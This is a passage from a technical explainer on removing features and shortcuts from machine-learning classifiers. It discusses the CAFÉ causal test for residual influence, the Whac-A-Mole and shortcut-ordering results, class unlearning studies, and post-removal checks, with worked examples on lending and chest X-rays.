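Blending causes the opposite problem. A unit that responds to women working as nurses carries information about both gender and profession, so neither keeping nor removing it is right. Blending may also help explain why steering on one cyber-threat unit ruined the model's ability to do mathematics, although steering that strongly could have done so by itself.

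Karvonen and colleagues' second test, targeted probe perturbation, can detect blending. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise each concept from the activations, and scores a unit for a concept by

score_i = (mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it) · (v_i · P)

where *P* is the probe's list of weights. If a unit averages 3 on biographies of women and 0.5 on others, and *v*_i · *P* is 0.8, its score for gender is 2. The test switches off the top units for one concept and measures the accuracy of all the probes. If the units separate the concepts cleanly, only the probe for that concept gets worse.

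Splitting matters less if the engineer removes a whole group of units. Ahsan and colleagues trained their autoencoders three times from different starting points. The worst-group result for ResNet50 on Waterbirds with 25 labels varied by less than a point, even though the individual units may well have differed. An engineer can also score groups of units with related meanings by switching off all the units in a group at once. In the example, the four gender units would score 6 as a group, the same as the single unit in the smaller autoencoder.

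## What still drives predictions after a feature is removed

After the bank's model unlearned applicants' precise location, its predicted risk still changed when someone moved house, because the model also used commute distance. This violates the fourth premise, that the target's influence is gone after unlearning. The fifth premise, that whatever the model relies on instead is no worse, needs separate tests, because a model can lose a feature and all its proxies and still depend on another shortcut.

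### Moving the applicant

CAFÉ, the test that Mazhar and Galhotra designed for unlearned features, changes a feature together with the features it affects. If an applicant moves from 10 to 30 kilometres outside the city, CAFÉ changes the commute distance as well as the location, whereas a test that changes only the location column leaves the commute the same. CAFÉ needs the model's predictions, some data, and a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it affects. In the bank's graph, location and workplace both have arrows to commute distance. Income may be correlated with location, but there is no arrow from location to income because moving house doesn't change anyone's salary.

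The test has four steps:

1. Choose two values of the removed feature. For a numerical feature, the default is a low value and a high one (the 10th and 90th percentiles).
2. Learn from the data how each downstream feature depends on its causes.
3. For each applicant, set the removed feature to the first value, recompute everything downstream of it, and run the model. Do the same with the second value.
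4. Record the difference between the two predictions.

When CAFÉ recomputes a feature, it keeps the difference between the applicant's value and the usual one. Suppose people who live 10 kilometres out usually travel 12 kilometres to work, but this applicant travels 15. If the usual journey from 30 kilometres out is 32, CAFÉ adds the same extra 3 kilometres and recomputes the applicant's commute as 35. A model that adds 0.004 to the risk for each kilometre of commuting then raises its prediction by 0.08, because the commute is 20 kilometres longer.

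The residual influence is the average size of this change:

I(M′) = (1/|T|) · Σ_x | M′(x₁) − M′(x₀) |

Here *M′* is the unlearned model, *T* is the set of applicants, and *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the two versions of applicant *x*, with the downstream changes included. Taking absolute values prevents increases for some applicants from cancelling decreases for others. The model passes if *I*(*M′*) is no larger than a tolerance δ, which the bank or a regulator must choose.

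The same method can show where the influence comes from. Changing location while holding commute distance fixed gives the direct influence of location, which is zero in this example. Letting only some downstream features change gives the influence that passes through those features.

### What the attribution tests missed

Mazhar and Galhotra first used simulated data, for which they could calculate the target feature's true influence. The data came from two standard causal networks, Insurance with 27 variables and ALARM with 37. For each network, they produced 60 unlearned models using four methods: retraining without the target's column, shuffling the column, gradient updates, and a method based on mutual information. They also trained 15 control models without the target or anything downstream of it, so the target had no influence on them.

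The table shows how many models each test flagged as still influenced by the target, with Insurance before the slash and ALARM after it.

| Test | Retrained without the column | All unlearned models | Controls (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, permutation importance and two similar tests | 0 / 0% | 75 / 75% | 0 / 0% |
| Average causal effect, estimated with the same graph | 47 / 0% | 50 / 2% | 0 / 7% |
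| Demographic parity | 27 / 0% | 18 / 0% | 40 / 0% |
| Attack that infers the feature from predictions | 13 / 7% | 27 / 12% | 33 / 13% |
| CAFÉ | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 0 / 0% |

On Insurance, models retrained without the column kept 84% of the target's influence, and on ALARM they kept 93%. SHAP and permutation importance were exactly zero for all of these models because the column was no longer there to score.

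Demographic parity detected proxies poorly here, though it has the advantage of not needing the column. It missed most of the unlearned models and gave false alarms on 40% of the Insurance controls. The controls in that network still use the target's own causes, so their predictions remain correlated with a feature that doesn't affect them.

CAFÉ's perfect record is partly due to the study's design. A control model ignores the target and everything downstream of it, so if the graph is correct, its two inputs are equivalent and it must give the same prediction for both. The researchers also judged every test by the definition of forgetting that CAFÉ implements. If the goal were only to match a retrained model, the retrained models would count as perfect. The researchers also set the tolerance to zero, so even an influence of 0.00001 is flagged. A harder test was to order pairs of features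 by their residual influence. CAFÉ ordered 92% to 93% of the pairs correctly, while the existing tests got at most 71% right.

The researchers then used real census data to predict people's income, retraining the model without one column at a time. They estimate that 32% of education's influence remained after its column was removed. Also removing occupation, its strongest proxy, lowered the estimate only to 27%, so deleting the most obvious substitute may achieve little. For sex, they estimate that 94% remained. Much of it passed through the family relationship column, which records whether someone is a husband or a wife.

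Nobody knows the true figures for the census data, and the estimates depend on an assumed causal order. The researchers put demographic facts first, then education, family status, employment, and finally working hours and capital, and let each variable affect all later ones. Under that assumption, changing a person's sex can also change their predicted occupation and hours. CAFÉ's overall figure treats all such routes as forbidden. If a policy allows some of them, an auditor should measure each route separately.

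### Hospital identity without a column

Mazhar and Galhotra also tested a concept, the hospital where an X-ray was taken. They used 2,000 small chest images to predict infiltration, an abnormal density in the lungs. They added a simulated scanner style for each hospital, with its own contrast and a grid pattern, so they could give the model the same chest image as if it came from either hospital.

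| Treatment | Residual influence of the hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2189 |
| Removing the hospital's metadata | 0.0370 |
| LEACE | 0.0148 |
| Training on paired scanner styles | 0.0127 |

None of the treatments removed the influence completely, not even LEACE, whose guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Still, an average change of 0.0148 is less than 7% of the original influence, and an engineer might reasonably tolerate it. The scanner styles were simpler than real ones, since two numbers described them completely.

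A second version of the experiment produced the opposite error. The hospital and the scanner style now shared a common cause, so they were correlated, but changing the hospital would not have changed the style. Once the metadata was removed, the hospital had no causal influence, and CAFÉ correctly gave it zero. A linear classifier could still predict the hospital from the activations, with a score of 0.724, where 0.5 is guessing. An engineer who only checked for stored information would therefore have rejected a model that didn't use the hospital in its predictions.

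The metal token in the corner doesn't cause the scanner's contrast settings, since the hospital determines both. If the engineer names the token as the target, CAFÉ won't target the contrast, and a classifier that has switched from the token to the contrast will pass. If the target is instead "taken at hospital A", the contrast is an effect of the target, so the same classifier will fail.

### The graph someone has to draw

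CAFÉ can't find a route that the graph leaves out. If the graph omits the arrow from location to commute distance, CAFÉ reports zero residual influence for the bank's model, as SHAP would. In the benchmark networks, deleting the arrow to the most influential downstream feature didn't hide any failures because other routes remained, but the bank's example has only one route.

Unnecessary arrows cause false alarms. A single wrong arrow to a feature that the controls used made CAFÉ flag 93% of the controls on Insurance and 80% on ALARM. A follow-up statistical check rejected all the wrong arrows, but also 3% of the true ones. An engineer who is unsure about an arrow should therefore include it and investigate any alarm. For a computed feature such as commute distance, the code that calculates it shows what it depends on.

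Mazhar and Galhotra didn't test graphs that someone had drawn to mislead. A company auditing its own model would have a motive to leave out an inconvenient arrow, so an outside auditor should check the graph as well as the result. Mazhar and Galhotra also leave open how to apply the test to text. Changing a person's gender in a biography means deciding which other words should change, and people may not agree on which ones.

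A small overall figure can also be misleading. In one simulated model, two routes had effects of +0.53 and −0.50, so the total was about 0.03, even though the model depended heavily on the target through both. A later change to either route would expose the dependence. In another, the average influence was 0.076 for the whole population but 0.39 for a group that made up a tenth of it. In a third, gradient updates lowered the overall influence by 30% but raised it from 0.07 to 0.28 in a group that the target had barely affected before.

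### Removing one of two shortcuts

Influence can also shift to a feature that has no connection with the one removed. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Zhiheng Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studied this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

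The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network loses when the background, the object or both point to the wrong answer, compared with its accuracy on pictures like those in training.

| Method | Shortcut labels used | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
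| DFR | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DFR | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Group DRO and the other two methods that used labels corrected for one shortcut but made the network worse when the other was misleading. An engineer who checked only the background would have considered Group DRO a success, although the loss from misleading objects had more than doubled.

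Some methods try to guess the labels from an early version of the network, and their results depended on how long that version had been trained. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One such method, EIIL, mostly corrected the background when it used the network from the first pass and the object when it used the network from the second. Both times, the other shortcut got worse. An importance ranking from a partly trained network could also put a different shortcut first depending on when in training it was made.

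Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a watermark to every test picture lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. But the watermark improved the network's recognition of cartons by 30 percentage points, and by 36 points when the last layer was trained on pictures with altered textures to reduce reliance on texture. This difference amounts to only three pictures, because the carton class has 50 test pictures. UrbanCars provides much better evidence.

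Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each shortcut, using pictures in which that shortcut has been altered. Another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method doesn't need a label for every picture, but someone has to know all the shortcuts.

### Why a group can get worse

The larger losses look as though the network had begun to rely more on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that this needn't be so. In a simple linear model, each feature has a fixed strength, which it adds to the score for the correct answer when it points the right way and subtracts when it misleads:

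score = core + (remaining shortcuts that help) − (remaining shortcuts that mislead)

The core is the evidence that really belongs to the task, such as the shape of a bird. The model is right if the score is above zero. Suppose the core has a strength of 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2:

| Shortcut removed | Neither misleads | Watermark misleads | Background misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
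| None | 9 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Watermark | 7 | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Background | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Removing the watermark raises the worst group's score from −3 to −1. But the model starts to misclassify the pictures in which only the background is misleading. In those pictures, the watermark had pointed to the correct answer and helped offset the background, whose strength remains 4.

Removing the background instead makes the model right for every group, even though the watermark remains. In general, the model is right for every group once the core feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined, and removing the strongest shortcuts first achieves this with the fewest removals. This is a good reason to remove shortcuts in ranked order, provided the ranking includes only shortcuts and measures their strength correctly. In Alavi's model, each further removal also improves the worst group's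 score, so removing only some of the shortcuts still helps that group, though it may hurt others.

The theory assumes that the shortcuts are independent of each other for a given label, but its main predictions held in a test with a deep network and photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water backgrounds and added watermarks to some of the pictures. On images where only the background was misleading, neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2%. On images where only the watermark was misleading, neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% before either was neutralised, 85.8% without the watermark, 93.4% without the background, and 98.2% without either. The background was the stronger shortcut, so removing the stronger one first was the better choice.

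Removing a feature carelessly can strengthen the shortcuts that remain. Alavi neutralised the background but, in 5% of the altered pictures, replaced the bird with one of the other class and kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, because the bird was no longer a fully reliable guide to the label, which made the watermark relatively more reliable. The same could happen with X-rays if blanking the corner sometimes covered the only visible sign of disease while the label remained "pneumonia".

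Studies that check a single shortcut can't detect these effects. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, report that unlearning reduced differences in predictions between groups by up to 97% for gender in smile detection and up to 95% for camera distance in bird photographs, with little loss of accuracy. These results are encouraging for post-hoc repair, but the researchers tested each dataset for only one known bias. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, such tests can confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, but not that it now uses relevant features.

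### Forgetting a shortcut by mistake

An unlearning procedure can also act on the wrong feature. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make image classifiers forget a whole class, such as water birds, when 99.5% of that class's training pictures had the same kind of background. They used gradient ascent on the class's pictures, which should have made the classifiers worse at recognising all of them.

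The typical pictures proved hard to forget, and accuracy on the few with an unusual background went up. A linear classifier trained to identify the background from the model's activations also became much less accurate after unlearning. The researchers conclude that the model had mainly dropped the background shortcut and kept the class, which they call "shortcut unlearning".

The test results suggest that the background shortcut was weaker but not gone. On a balanced set of new pictures, the model still recognised 45% of the water birds on one kind of background and only about 2% on the other. If it had stopped using the background, the two figures should have been close. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that an instruction to forget a class affected different pictures of that class very differently.

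The proposed remedy, CUPID, sorts the pictures by how much the model's error on each one rises after a small change to the parameters. The typical pictures are usually less sensitive, so CUPID treats the most sensitive 5% as the ones the model recognises by their real features. It uses them to decide which parameters to change and in which direction. On balanced test sets, the models then recognised 6.0% of the forgotten class for birds (compared with 8.7% for the best alternative on that set), 3.8% for human actions (30.3%) and 8.3% for animals (23.0%).

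An engineer removing a hospital marker has the opposite aim but could run into the same problem. Most of the pneumonia cases come from hospital A, so gradient ascent on A's X-rays might weaken the link between lung opacity and pneumonia and leave the marker's influence largely intact. Updates like those of Warnecke and colleagues, which compare each image with a copy in which only the marker has changed, are less likely to do this.

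### How deleting data can create a feature

With UrbanCars and in Alavi's model, the remaining shortcut was there from the start. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, by Polina Dolgova, Amartya Sanyal and Sebastian Stich, gives a theoretical example in which two signals cancel, so retraining without a small group of records produces a feature that the original model never had.

Besides the shortcut, every record contains two numbers that can each be positive or negative. Neither is informative alone, but the sign of their product matches the label in the large group and is the opposite of it in the small one. If the small group is 1% of the data, the numbers are scaled so that the product has a size of 0.01 in the large group and 0.99 in the small one. Its average agreement with the label is therefore

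0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The product seems useless until the small group is deleted. Both the product and the shortcut then match the label in every remaining record, but with enough training, the product dominates in this particular network when it is retrained. The network's response to the product comes from weights that reinforce each other, so the product's contribution multiplies with each further increase in the shortcut's weight.

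The same argument works if the small group is less than 1% of the data. The researchers regard the product as the real signal, and on that view the change of feature in this case is an improvement. The example requires an exact cancellation, so it proves that a small deletion can have this effect but not that it often does.

In the experiments with eight unlearning methods, the network was a small vision transformer, and the deleted fifth of the data was 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. To compare features, the researchers looked for patterns in the activations that recurred across 20 retrained models, then checked whether the unlearned models had similar patterns. The share that was missing is

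D = √( Σ_t (w_t d_t)² ) / √( Σ_t w_t² )

where *w*_t is the strength of feature *t* in the retrained models, and *d*_t ranges from 0 if the unlearned models have a close match to 1 if they have nothing like it. With two features of strengths 3 and 4, of which only the stronger is missing, *D* is 4/5.

The next table adds the missing features and the recognition of forgotten classes to the earlier flower results. The researchers measured the missing features on the same photographs, from the Flowers-102 collection.

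| Method | Forgotten classes still recognised | Missing features, *D* | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0% | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
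| Random labels | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Influence unlearning gave the best accuracy on flowers, but it hardly changed the network, which kept its useful features and still recognized the classes it was supposed to forget as well as before. The other seven methods nearly eliminated recognition of those classes, but accuracy on flowers fell by about 5 to 15 points. Accuracy generally fell further as more features were lost, although NegGrad+ did better than its score would suggest.

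To test whether the missing features caused the loss, the researchers added those features from the retrained networks to the SalUn networks. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features didn't have the same effect. They also trained new last layers on the retained data plus half of the forgotten pictures. The more an unlearned network's features differed from the retrained networks' features, the more its accuracy on the forgotten classes tended to differ. Representation unlearning had come closest to retraining on the standard measures, but its features for the forgotten pictures differed most from those of the retrained networks.

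All of these experiments delete records, not features. The closest to feature unlearning is a test in which Dolgova and colleagues deleted blue-bordered pictures of sea animals and green-bordered pictures of plants, which made up 4.64% of the training data. The border colours were a shortcut for those classes, and the unlearned networks again differed from the retrained ones in their features. But they deleted whole pictures, including the fish or the flower, whereas feature unlearning would have changed the colour and kept the rest.

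The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how a classifier would behave after losing a hospital marker, but the mechanism is more general. Blanking or shuffling a feature, like deleting records, changes which other features are useful for predicting the label, so further training can strengthen a feature that the original model barely used. This is how the lender's model came to use the commute. The experiments also show that a model can pass the usual tests of forgetting and still have lost features it needs for later work.

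### Checks after a removal

The engineer with the hospital marker should first list everything that the target affects, including doubtful cases, and change all of it together. If the target is hospital A, the engineer would show the classifier the same chest image with each hospital's token and scanner settings. The engineer should record how much the pneumonia score changes, not just whether the diagnosis does. Alavi trained a classifier with eight shortcuts, and altering one rarely changed its answer because the other seven still supported it. Counting changed answers revealed none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the score revealed all eight.

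Both the results and the accuracy need to be broken down by group, and by route if there are several. Two known shortcuts, such as the marker and the signs of a portable scanner, give four groups to check: neither shortcut misleads, only the marker does, only the scanner signs do, or both do. Alavi recommends reporting every such group. The comparison should include the original classifier, since a poor result for one group may predate the removal.

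Images from a third hospital can reveal shortcuts that nobody has listed. If no such images are available, the engineer can build a test set in which the known correlation is reversed. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested several methods of reducing reliance on shortcuts this way. On handwritten digits, the methods helped little when the shortcut matched the label in up to 85% of training images, but improved the score by about 5 to 10 points at 95%. The gains varied more on chest X-rays. A small improvement may therefore mean that the model didn't rely much on the shortcut to begin with, so the same test is worth running before the removal as well.

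An engineer can use a new feature-importance ranking to look for features that have replaced the target, but should compare scores instead of positions. If the marker scored 3, lung opacity 2 and the portable scanner 1, then perfectly removing the marker moves the scanner from third place to second even if its score is still 1. If the scanner's score has risen from 1 to 2.5, the engineer should test it in a separate experiment.

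These checks apply to one version of the model. Fine-tuning it on next year's X-rays could bring back the marker's influence or strengthen a different shortcut, so the engineer should repeat them after every update. This takes little time for a model that uses tabular data. CAFÉ's basic test took less than a fifth of a second on a laptop, excluding the time needed to learn how the features affect each other.
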